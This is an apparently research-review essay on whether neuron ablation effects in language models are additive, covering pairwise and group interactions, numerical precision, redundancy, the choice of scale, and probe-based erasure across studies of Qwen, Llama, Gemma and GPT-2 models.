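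These figures are for the most affected token in the vocabulary, so the few tokens in a logit gap would usually change less. An experimenter can also avoid both problems by using the same batch size and software for every run. But rounding still differs between runs, because ablating a neuron slightly changes the numbers in all later layers. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit runs with FP32 runs in five models, including three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the error grew roughly exponentially with depth. Most of it came from rounding results to 16 bits between operations, because the operations themselves mostly use 32 bits.

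The order of additions also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example where adding the same numbers in a different order changes the total in BF16 but not in FP32.

Liu and colleagues say perturbation probing has the advantage of working at any precision, including BF16. That may be true for ranking neurons, but measuring small interactions is more demanding because it requires subtracting nearly equal numbers. The obvious remedy is to use FP32. Zhu and colleagues report that FP32 can make text generation up to 13 times slower, but that isn't a serious problem for an experiment with about 2,000 short runs.

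### What a better report would contain

Vaidyanathan and colleagues set a good example to follow. In one test, they gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. They ablated the early feed-forward blocks singly and in pairs on 1,000 prompts, and reported each interaction with its sign and a 95% confidence interval.

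Ablating block 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction was +0.216 ± 0.013, so the blocks partly make up for each other. Blocks 0 and 1 had an interaction of −0.286 ± 0.018, as expected if block 1 relies on what block 0 computes. Without their signs, both interactions would look like moderate violations of additivity, even though the relationships are opposite. The signs stayed the same when the researchers replaced mean ablation with resample ablation.

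With 16 prompts instead of 1,000, these intervals would be about eight times as wide. The interaction between blocks 1 and 2 would still be clearly positive, at +0.22 ± 0.10, but the one between blocks 1 and 3, which was −0.039 ± 0.011, would have an interval of about ± 0.09 and be indistinguishable from zero.

A better report would list the two single effects and the signed interaction for each pair of neurons, in logits, with an interval calculated over prompts. It would also describe the filter, state how many pairs it removed, and give the results with and without filtering. The experimenters could measure the noise floor by running the same test on neurons that have no real effect on the gap, since any interactions there would be numerical error.

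The individual pairs matter because an average over all of them can hide a pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* plots the size of the interaction for each pair of heads in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit, with the heads grouped by role. The strong interactions form a block among the primary heads and their backups.

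## From pairs to groups of neurons

A group of 50 neurons contains 1,225 pairs, and their interactions accumulate, so even a mean ε as small as the 0.022 on Qwen3-4B does not establish that 50 single measurements could predict the effect of removing all 50 together. The total interaction could be negligible or larger than the effect itself, depending mostly on whether the interactions share a sign, which ε does not record.

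### How small interactions accumulate

Suppose a group has K neurons, each with the same single effect e, and every pair has the same interaction I. Leaving aside interactions among three or more neurons, the group's effect is

E(group) = K e + [K(K − 1)/2] I

because K neurons form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing the second term by the first gives the deviation from additivity, as a fraction of the summed single effects:

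deviation = (K − 1) I / 2e

One pair has a joint effect of 2e + I, which is close to 2e if I is small, so ε is about |I| / 2e. The size of the relative deviation for the group is therefore about (K − 1)ε. For 50 neurons with an ε of 0.022, that is 49 × 0.022 = 1.08, or 108%. Removing the group then has about twice the predicted effect if all the interactions are positive, and leaves F roughly unchanged if they are all negative, because they cancel the sum of the individual effects.

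If the interactions have random signs, their total is much smaller. The sum of n terms with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term, so 1,225 interactions add up to about 35|I|. Since |I| is about 2 × 0.022e, this is 1.54e, or 3.1% of the summed effect of 50e. The percentage hardly depends on the group size K, because the typical total of the interactions and the sum of the single effects both grow in proportion to K.

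| Neurons | Pairs | Deviation, same sign | Typical deviation, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 12 | 66 | 24% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 108% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 438% | 3.1% |

Even a slight imbalance in sign matters. If 55% of the interactions are positive and 45% negative, the deviation is a tenth of what it would be if they all had the same sign, or 11% for 50 neurons. Telling a 55–45 split from an even one would take about 400 independent pairs, so the 43 signed interactions that Liu and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B are too few to show which column applies.

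108% is probably too high for the real circuit. An interaction scales with both neurons' activations, so the weaker neurons in a group of 50 should interact less, even relative to their own effects. Some or all of the measured ε could also be rounding error. Rounding error doesn't accumulate this way, because ablating a group is a single measurement with its own error. The true deviation could be close to zero, but a mean ε of 0.022 isn't enough to show that either.

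### Interactions that pairs cannot reveal

Perfect additivity in every pair would still not be enough. Consider a toy network with three inputs, all equal to 1, and a backup that switches on only when all three are gone:

F = x + y + z + 2(1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)

Removing any one input lowers F from 3 to 2, and removing any two lowers it to 1, so all three pairs are exactly additive (ε = 0). If all three effects added up, removing all three inputs would lower F to 0, but the backup raises it to 2, so the group's effect is 1 instead of 3.

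Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a group is the sum of its single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the same expansion. The term for three neurons is whatever the single effects and pairwise interactions leave unexplained:

I(A, B, C) = E(A, B and C) − E(A) − E(B) − E(C) − I(A, B) − I(A, C) − I(B, C)

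A group of 50 has 19,600 such terms, and another 230,300 for sets of four. A pairwise test measures none of them.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured some three-way effects in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov removed features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from the model's activations. Removing two related features together had about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone. For three features the ratio fell to 0.59, which Kendiukhov interprets as redundancy deepening with each added feature.

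Pairwise interactions alone would make the ratio fall further than it does. If the features have equal effects e, a pairwise ratio of 0.74 means an interaction of −0.52e. Three such interactions reduce the summed effect from 3e to 1.44e, a ratio of 0.48. The measured 0.59 therefore implies a positive three-way interaction, which offsets part of the pairwise redundancy. Geneformer's features are very different from a language model's neurons, but the example shows that correcting for every pair can still leave a large error.

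In the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name, replacing the outputs of more attention heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with outputs from other prompts, which lowered the logit gap by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than the sum of the two effects (6.19) and less than the effect of replacing the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but favour the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

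Testing a group directly avoids the problem of counting interactions. The experimenter ablates each neuron alone, ablates the whole group once, and compares the group's effect with the sum of the individual effects. The difference is the total of the interactions of every order. For 50 neurons this takes 52 runs per prompt, including the untouched one, while testing all the pairs takes 1,276. The group test shows whether the effects add up for that group, but not which neurons interact.

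### Group predictions on two models

Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing large groups with a sum, but not with the sum of measured single effects. Their prediction adds up the neurons' direct contributions to the residual stream's component along d, which are c_n a_n for a neuron with activation a_n and coupling c_n. Removing a group should therefore change that component by

predicted change = −(sum of c_n a_n over the group)

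They compared this prediction with the measured change in d · h, a linear reading of the last layer's output. The test used the same 16 prompts and trained response template as the pairwise test.

| Neurons removed | Qwen3-4B, predicted | Qwen3-4B, measured | Qwen3-4B, relative error | Llama-3.2-3B, measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −38.5 | −37.9 | 3.7% | 1.11 |
| 200 | −53.5 | −56.9 | 6.7% | 1.22 |
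| 1,000 | −61.4 | −66.1 | 8.6% | 1.37 |

On Qwen3-4B the predictions were accurate, and across prompts they correlated with the measurements at 0.97 to 0.99. On Llama-3.2-3B the measured change was 11% to 37% larger than predicted, depending on group size. Liu and colleagues attribute the excess to higher-order terms.

The linear reading differs from the logit gap because it leaves out the rescaling in the final normalisation. It must be taken before that step because the contributions of all blocks form an exact sum only up to that point. The published gap figures for this experiment also use the highest logit on each side instead of the average.

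On Qwen3-4B, removing 1,000 neurons instead of 200 increased the change in the linear reading by 16%, but the fall in the logit gap grew from 56% to 120%. A prediction that is accurate to 8.6% for the linear reading can therefore be a poor guide to the logit gap.

Another problem, which would remain even without normalisation, is that direct contributions can add up to exactly the joint effect of a group whose single effects don't add. In the earlier example, where neuron B relays part of neuron A's signal, the single effects sum to 5 but the joint effect is 4.6. The direct contributions, 1.6 and 3, do sum to 4.6, because that sum includes the relayed signal only once.

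The comparison measures the response of everything outside the group. Turning a neuron off removes its direct contribution, whatever the other neurons do, so any gap between prediction and measurement must come from components that are still running. On Qwen3-4B, their net response was small, perhaps because most of the removed neurons are in the last few layers and little of the network comes after them to respond. On Llama-3.2-3B, the remaining components added to the change, and they added more as the group grew. The signed pair interactions on that model had shown no sign of a systematic correction, although the two tests measure different things.

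Another check by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing additivity on the gap itself. Of the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, 22 have output columns that point along d, and the other 28 have columns that point against it. Removing both subgroups together lowered the gap by an amount within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects. They take this to confirm that the effects of single neurons add up.

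It is weaker than that, because interactions within each subgroup affect both sides of the comparison and cancel out. Only the 616 pairs and the larger sets that span the two subgroups count. If the neurons had equal effects and each of those pairs had an ε of 0.022, the deviation would be about 54% if the interactions all had the same sign and about 2% if their signs were random. The deviation of 12.6% is in between, which suggests that the interactions partly cancel but one sign outweighs the other. This is only a rough guide because the neurons' effects aren't equal, but the deviation is almost six times the mean ε for pairs.

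### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) makes the comparison that these checks leave out. It responds to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether its neurons act independently.

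Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, few enough to measure them all. Yavuz used hidden activations, as in the pairwise test, and measured the logit gap between the correct answer and one alternative. Six neurons in each group had the largest measured single effects, and the other six had the next-largest gradient-based estimates.

For each subset, Yavuz compared the measured effect with the sum of its neurons' individual effects, then fitted a straight line through the origin. A slope of 1 means the measured effects match the sums on average. R² measures how closely the subsets follow the line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

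Study 1 used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the gap by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The additive fit was nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00. No pair interacted strongly enough to pass the study's threshold. The results held up on ten new questions, where setting the same 12 neurons to zero reduced the gap by 24%.

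Yavuz then replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. This changed the gap by between −1% and 0% on average, whether or not the other question had the same correct option. The neurons' activations were almost the same on every question. They had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12.

The neurons therefore supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris or any other capital. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options. The group passes the usual tests, including additivity, but additivity describes how effects combine, so it can't show what the neurons represent.

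This warning applies most strongly to neurons chosen by zero ablation. Perturbation probing, which scores differences between prompts, would rank these neurons low when comparing two questions about capitals. The neurons it selects are more likely to carry information that varies, but that alone doesn't make their effects additive.

The near-perfect additivity may also be partly due to the choice of layers. All 12 neurons came from two layers, so at least 30 of the 66 pairs in each group shared a layer. In the published ranking for Qwen3-4B, only 18 of 105 pairs share a layer.

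### Patching neurons on two-hop questions

In Study 2, the alternative answer was an intermediate step in the reasoning. For example, answering "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" takes two steps, from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz measured the gap between "Paris" and "France", then copied in 12 activations from a run on a simpler question whose answer is "France". If the effect is larger than the original gap, the model's answer changes to "France".

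Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept the 10 or 11 that it could answer with a clear margin. Copying the 12 activations flipped most of the answers, while copying 12 random ones never flipped any.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the full group | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Full group's effect ÷ original gap (median) | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
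| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs above the interaction threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

The R² values show that single-neuron effects predict quite well which subsets have strong effects and which have weak ones. But R² measures the fit after scaling by the slope, so a general shortfall doesn't lower it. The slopes show that a subset's effect was, on average, about 20% smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Yet only about 1% of pairs passed the interaction threshold.

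These results are compatible because small interactions that share a sign can add up to a large effect while each stays below the threshold. A pair was counted only if it deviated from additivity by at least 5% of the full group's effect. If all 66 pairs were just under that limit and had the same sign, their interactions would total nearly 3.3 times the full effect, and the pair count would still be zero.

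Much smaller interactions are enough to explain the slopes. Suppose all 12 neurons have equal effects, and each pair has a negative interaction whose size is 1% of the full group's effect, a fifth of the threshold. Fitting all the subsets then gives a slope of 0.79. The full group's effect is 40% smaller than the sum of the single effects, although ε for each pair is only about 0.04, less than twice the mean ε on Qwen3-4B.

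In practice, the threshold was often higher than 5%, because Yavuz also required an interaction to be at least three times the noise floor. Study 2 used 16-bit numbers, and its noise floor was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. At the top of that range, an interaction had to reach 1.5 logits, which is nearly a fifth of a full effect of 8 logits, a roughly typical size for these questions. Yavuz acknowledges that smaller interactions could have gone undetected.

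### Different neurons, same flip

Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Among the questions that the full group flipped, Yavuz found such subsets for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz identified these flips from the logit gap alone and did not check the text that the models generated with these subsets patched.

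The neurons' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which helps explain why these subsets are so common. If effects added exactly and no neuron's effect opposed the others, two separate subsets could both flip the answer only if the full group's effect were more than twice the original gap. The median effects were below that threshold in all three models. But in the example with equal neurons and small negative interactions, half of the group produces 68% of the full effect instead of 50%, so either half can flip the answer once the full effect reaches about 1.5 times the gap.

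Separate flipping subsets were also more common when the original gap was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a gap below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and describes the pattern as exploratory. One would expect this pattern, because a small gap takes fewer neurons to close.

The six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B to continue after "an" are similarly interchangeable. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, the strongest of them restores most of the prediction by itself, reducing the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but two of the others can restore the prediction without it. A group that copies names from earlier in the prompt has less redundancy, and removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

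One strong unit can also mask the effects of the other units in its group. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, studied arithmetic problems that Qwen2-7B normally answers correctly. Their units were entries of a feed-forward block's output vector, not hidden activations. Replacing one entry with its average value left at most 3% of the answers correct, and replacing 475 entries, including that one, left at most 1%. In a later layer, replacing two entries one at a time changed 46% and 57% of one set of answers, while replacing a group of 860 that included both changed 61%.

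Those percentages can't exceed 100%, so they could never have added up. Even so, they show why a large group effect is poor evidence that many units contribute. Sovrano and colleagues therefore designed a search for important units that doesn't assume additivity.

### How far the subset results extend

Yavuz also tested whether the groups from Study 2 were specific to their questions. Rewording the questions barely changed the ranking of the subsets, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On different questions, the same neurons had a median effect of 9% to 18% of the gap, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question.

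Copying activations from an unrelated two-hop question still reduced the gap by a median of 85% to 92%, so not all of the effect comes from the copied content. Much of the flip may come from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "France". This control has the same purpose as the swap in Study 1, but here it shows that the neurons' values do matter.

The study is small, with at most 11 two-hop questions per model and a largest model of 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz used only one random group per question for comparison and revised several definitions during the pilot runs. The selection also favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

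The interventions changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, which excluded interactions through attention to earlier positions. The slopes could therefore be different under the ablations that Liu and colleagues used. A few hundred random subsets of the 50 neurons in their circuit would be enough to estimate the slope in an equivalent test.

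## What a passed or failed test shows

If two neurons have single effects of 2 and 3 and a joint effect of 5, the pair passes the test. This supports the prediction that these neurons' single effects add up to their joint effect on these prompts, with this intervention and this score. The result is weaker evidence of additivity for other neurons, prompts, interventions or scores.

The prompts and the score determine which neurons a researcher tests. When Liu and colleagues repeated their ranking on a narrower subject, only 66% of the top 50 neurons stayed in the top 50, and the top-ranked neuron fell below 500th place. Replacing one of the tokens that define the logit gap with an entirely different token left an overlap of 30%.

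The choice of intervention matters because the test measures a pair of neurons in only four settings: both on, either one off, and both off. Some researchers amplify neurons instead of removing them. When Liu and colleagues doubled ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, the model corrected false premises in 88% of 200 questions, up from 52%, but a fivefold increase made its text less coherent. No one could have predicted either result from additivity under removal. For example, the function F = x + y + xy(1 − x)(1 − y) is exactly additive when each input is 0 or 1. Starting from x = y = 1, doubling either input raises F from 2 to 3. If these effects added up, doubling both would give 4, but it gives 8.

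A pass also covers few pairs. If 28 pairs survived the filter on Qwen3-4B and none interacted strongly, up to 10% of similar pairs could still interact strongly, at 95% confidence. For 15 pairs, the limit is 18%. Both limits are too low because pairs that share a neuron aren't independent samples.

### Redundant neurons and the filter

On Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which at least one neuron had a single effect above 0.5 logits. Two neurons that fully back each other up, like the inputs of the OR network, both have single effects of zero, so the filter removes them. These pairs would fail the test worst, with an ε of 1. The filter can keep pairs that only partly back each other up. For example, if each neuron has a single effect of 0.6 logits and their joint effect is 2 logits, the pair is kept and has an ε of 0.4.

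Researchers have reported redundancy in language models for years. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neuron sets that store the same fact, at least one of which must be active for the model to express it. Each set may also store other facts, so the two are not simple duplicates. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups, in which each set of neurons can express the fact alone. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, although the model used the feature that the unit carried. For many of the questions that Yavuz studied, two sets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

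Testing neurons one at a time can miss a large joint effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six drastically changed the model's predictions on 8,000 prompts, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, at least when most other neurons in their layers were switched off.

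The best reason for the filter is that ε is mostly noise when effects are small. This instability comes from the denominator of ε, the joint effect, so filtering on the joint effect instead would solve the same problem and keep redundant pairs. It would need no new runs, because Liu and colleagues had already ablated all 105 pairs.

That still leaves neurons outside the top 15. Testing every pair among the top 300 would mean 44,850 pairs and about 370 times as many runs, which would take a lot of compute but is possible. Even testing all these pairs would miss some kinds of backup. Suppose a behaviour survives as long as any three of five neurons are active. Removing one or two has no effect, so all single effects and pairwise interactions are zero, and the neurons' importance shows only when at least three are removed.

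Ablating the whole group catches this case, but opposite interactions within the group can cancel. In a group made of one AND pair and one OR pair, the single effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 2. The joint effect is also 2, so the group looks additive although neither pair is. A group test also can't detect backups outside the group, such as attention heads. Pair tests and group tests miss different things, so it makes sense to run both.

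Restoring neurons is another option. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides circuits into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add. It shows that removing components one at a time fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while restoring components to a corrupted run fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. The paper's method runs both searches and compares the results, which avoids testing every combination of components, since that quickly becomes unmanageable.

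The same comparison works for two neurons. If both are off, switching A back on raises F by

R(A) = E(A and B) − E(B) = E(A) + I(A, B)

so the interaction is the difference between A's effect when restored and its effect when removed. For a group of 50, an experimenter could remove each neuron from the full model, then remove all 50 and restore each one. This takes 102 runs per prompt, against 1,276 for all the pairs. A neuron that matters much more when restored than when removed is probably a backup. The method fails on the three-of-five example, where restoring one neuron achieves nothing, but there the group ablation, which is one of the 102 runs, reveals the problem.

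### Additive on which scale?

Measuring effects by the probability of an answer, or by KL divergence, can make neurons look as if they interact even when their effects add exactly. In the earlier example, a model chooses between two tokens with a gap of 4, and removing each neuron lowers the gap by 2. The table shows the preferred token's values on four scales.

| Score | Untouched | One removed | Both removed | Interaction | ε |
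|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | +0.28 | 0.58 |
| Log probability | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.69 | +0.46 | 0.68 |
| Odds | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 | −40.8 | 0.76 |

Each single removal lowers the probability by 0.10, and the joint removal lowers it by 0.48. On the odds scale, the interaction changes sign, although the network is the same in every row.

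Epidemiologists know that whether two factors interact depends on whether their effects are compared on an additive or a multiplicative scale, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. If both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of those scales. The logit gap between two tokens is the logarithm of their odds, so effects that add on the gap multiply on the odds. If both neurons have an effect, a perfect pass on one of these measures therefore guarantees a failure on the other.

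The logit gap is the better choice for studying how a network works, because it is the scale closest to the sum in the residual stream. A developer who wants to know how often the model gives a certain answer needs probabilities or counts. Liu and colleagues found that the sign of the gap matched the model's reply on 94% to 100% of prompts in three model families. The sign is therefore a good guide to which answer the model gives, but it doesn't show whether effects on the number of changed answers add up.

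In Qwen3.5-2B, removing one neuron flipped 1 of 16 prompts, removing another flipped 2, and removing both flipped 5. The researchers conclude that the circuit is "cooperative, not hierarchical".

The threshold effect described earlier could account for all of this. The untouched model corrected 14 of the 16 false statements. If each neuron lowered the gap by a fixed amount and the effects added exactly, the pair could flip from 2 to 14 prompts, depending on how many gaps were too large for either neuron to close alone but small enough for both to close together. Gaps in this model can be small, such as the 1.24 logits for the false premise that London is the capital of France.

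If the 16 gaps follow a bell curve, the number of flips expected from adding the two neurons' effects can be roughly estimated. The model fails on 2 prompts when untouched, on 3 without the first neuron and on 4 without the second. These counts imply that removing the neurons shifts the curve by 0.26 and 0.48 standard deviations, respectively. Shifting it by the sum gives about 5.4 failures, or 3.4 flips after subtracting the original 2 failures. The observed 5 flips is higher, but with 16 prompts a difference of 1.6 is well within chance. If the difference were real, ε would be about 0.26 on the gap, compared with 0.4 on the counts.

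In a replication, Liu and colleagues removed the neurons one after another in five further runs, each on a random 8 of the 16 prompts. The average number of corrections fell from 5.6 to 1.8 after two neurons were removed and to 0 after five. On the full set, the number fell from 14 to 9 and then to 4, so random halves should average 7, 4.5 and 2. If four prompts still produced corrections after five neurons were removed, five random halves would almost never all miss them, so the replication probably used different settings. It confirms a steep fall, but it can't show an interaction because it didn't include removing the second neuron alone.

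### Sums that hold despite interactions

Causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a chosen component and a part that doesn't, has a related difficulty. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied it to neurons. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe a joint effort. They swapped one kind of verb for the other and measured y, the odds that the model denies the implication. Then they repeated the swap with a neuron held at its value for the original verb:

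log(y_swap / y_original) = log(y_swap / y_held) + log(y_held / y_original)

The total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect through the neuron. Ban and colleagues point out that this holds on the log-odds scale even with interactions and nonlinearities, whereas the definitions in earlier work on language models guaranteed it only for linear models.

The parts sum to the total partly because the term y_held cancels, and it would also cancel if the effects were differences instead of logarithms. The choice of scale does affect the size of each part. The earlier definitions measured the indirect effect with the original verb in place, so nothing cancelled. In the newer ones, any interaction between the verb and the neuron becomes part of the indirect effect. As Igelström and colleagues note, definitions that always sum to the total generally do so by including the interaction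 in one of the effects. An exact sum of this kind is therefore not evidence that neurons act independently, just as integrated gradients can sum to the total in a network that is far from additive.

### Behaviours without causal neurons

Liu and colleagues applied perturbation probing to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered the logit gap by 64% for the trained response template and by 80% for the correction of false premises. It had no effect for the other six behaviours: choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, starting to reason step by step, recognising maths problems, calling tools and writing code.

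Larger ablations changed little. Removing 200 neurons for language choice never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese, and removing 200 for factual recall lost at most 1 of 16 answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the neurons responding strongly when the prompt changes but writing only weakly along d, while attention carries the behaviour. Ranking in the top 50 therefore doesn't show that a neuron matters to the behaviour.

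The pairwise test is uninformative for these six behaviours because the single and joint effects are all about zero, which makes the neurons trivially additive and ε a ratio of two noisy numbers. The group ablations are more informative. If removing 200 neurons together has no effect, redundancy within the group can't be the whole explanation, although something outside the group might compensate for their removal. For language choice, there is also direct evidence of another route, since adding a suitable vector to the residual stream in a middle layer switched the output from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts.

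To predict whether removing neurons will have an effect, Liu and colleagues use a separate check, the FFN/Skip ratio. It compares what the last feed-forward block adds along d with what the residual stream already contained along d when it entered the last layer:

FFN/Skip = |d · f| / |d · h|

Here f is the block's output and h is the incoming stream. If the stream has a component of 8 along d and the block adds 4, the ratio is 0.5. The higher the ratio, the more of the behaviour comes from the last block rather than from earlier layers.

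Removal tended to work above a ratio of 0.3 and to fail below 0.2, though Liu and colleagues say they based these limits on the data rather than deriving them. On Qwen3-4B, the ratio was 0.57 for both behaviours with causal neurons and 0.20 for language choice. They report no ratio for the other five behaviours, so the check has only one reported negative case on this model.

For the response template, the ratio predicted the drop in the gap across 13 models with an R² of 0.81. The relationship is much weaker across the six models for which the published comparison with gradient methods lists both the ratio and the drop.

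| Model | FFN/Skip | Drop after removing top 50 | Pairwise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% | not done |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% | noise |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% | usable |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% | usable |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% | signed interactions only |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% | noise |

A straight line fitted to these six points has an R² of only about 0.11. Six models are too few to refute the larger result, but two of them, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-4B, are clear exceptions. Gemma-3-4B has a ratio of 0.20 and a drop of 39%. The definition is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues report an R² of 0.52 for a version based only on feed-forward blocks, but the formula they print also includes only those blocks.

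The last column of the table matters most for additivity. All four models in the main pairwise test have ratios above 0.3, but the results for two of them were noise. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest ratio and a large group effect, but that effect is spread over so many neurons that no single neuron's effect is measurable. The ratio may help predict whether removing a group will work, but it does not indicate whether the members' effects add up.

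### Removing a neuron without removing its information

Researchers often treat a large effect as proof that a model needs the information a component carries. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this reasoning on directions in the model's hidden state rather than on neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a variable from that state, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. Researchers remove the direction the probe uses and check whether the model gets worse at its task.

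Jiang trained a new probe after the removal, and it could still read the variable. In one network, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original in 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run. Other directions still carried the information, so the size of the drop in task performance could not show whether the model needed it.

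The simplest case is a state that holds the same value y twice, as (y, y). Removing the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. The effect of the removal on the model depends on which copy the later layers use. Whether the effects add up also depends on this, as the table shows for y = 1.

| What later layers use | Effect of removing copy 1 | Effect of removing copy 2 | Joint effect | ε |
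|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The average of both | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Whichever copy is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The information is equally redundant in every row, but the pair passes the test in two of them, because additivity depends on how later layers use the copies, not on how many exist. So even a perfect pass doesn't show that removing either neuron erases any information.

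Jiang's better test removes one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance or the process reaches a fixed limit. On two tasks, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' above-chance accuracy. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The models did depend on the information, and the original ablations had failed to remove it.

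One limitation is that most of the networks had only four layers. In two larger pretrained models the losses were 71% and 89%, but the procedure often reached its limit before removing everything a probe could read. The procedure also guarantees at most that no linear probe can read the variable, which may survive in a nonlinear form. In one training run, no linear probe could read the variable after erasure, but the model still solved the task.

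None of this undermines additivity as a prediction about removals. If removing two neurons separately has effects of 2 and 3, and removing both has an effect of 5, that remains true wherever else the model stores the information. The problem arises when researchers describe the neurons as the place where the model stores some piece of knowledge. Additive neurons may not carry that knowledge at all. Yavuz's capital-city neurons were almost perfectly additive but showed no sign of carrying information about any capital.

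### What a failure shows

A high ε can come from a real interaction, but also from noise, a joint effect near zero, or an unsuitable scale. Before interpreting a failure, an experimenter should check that the interaction in logits is larger than the numerical error and persists across prompts.

If the test fails, the most useful clue is whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Two works on redundancy interpret this difference in opposite ways. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* finds that removing a block has a larger effect than the summed effects of removing its parts, and interprets this as redundancy. Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" for the opposite result in Geneformer, where removing related features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects.

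The first interpretation fits the toy networks, where the joint effect exceeds the sum for OR and falls below it for AND. Kendiukhov also found no joint effects above the sum, and takes this as a sign that the model doesn't combine related features through logical operations. But an AND operation would produce this pattern too, so the result doesn't rule one out. The pattern could also arise because the features depend on one another, or because the measured change has a ceiling that one removal nearly reaches.

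When the test fails, single-neuron scores can still rank subsets fairly well, as in Yavuz's two-hop questions. The neurons may also still belong together. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that a task requires. For understanding a mechanism, a reliable interaction may be more informative than a pass, because it shows that two components affect each other's contribution.

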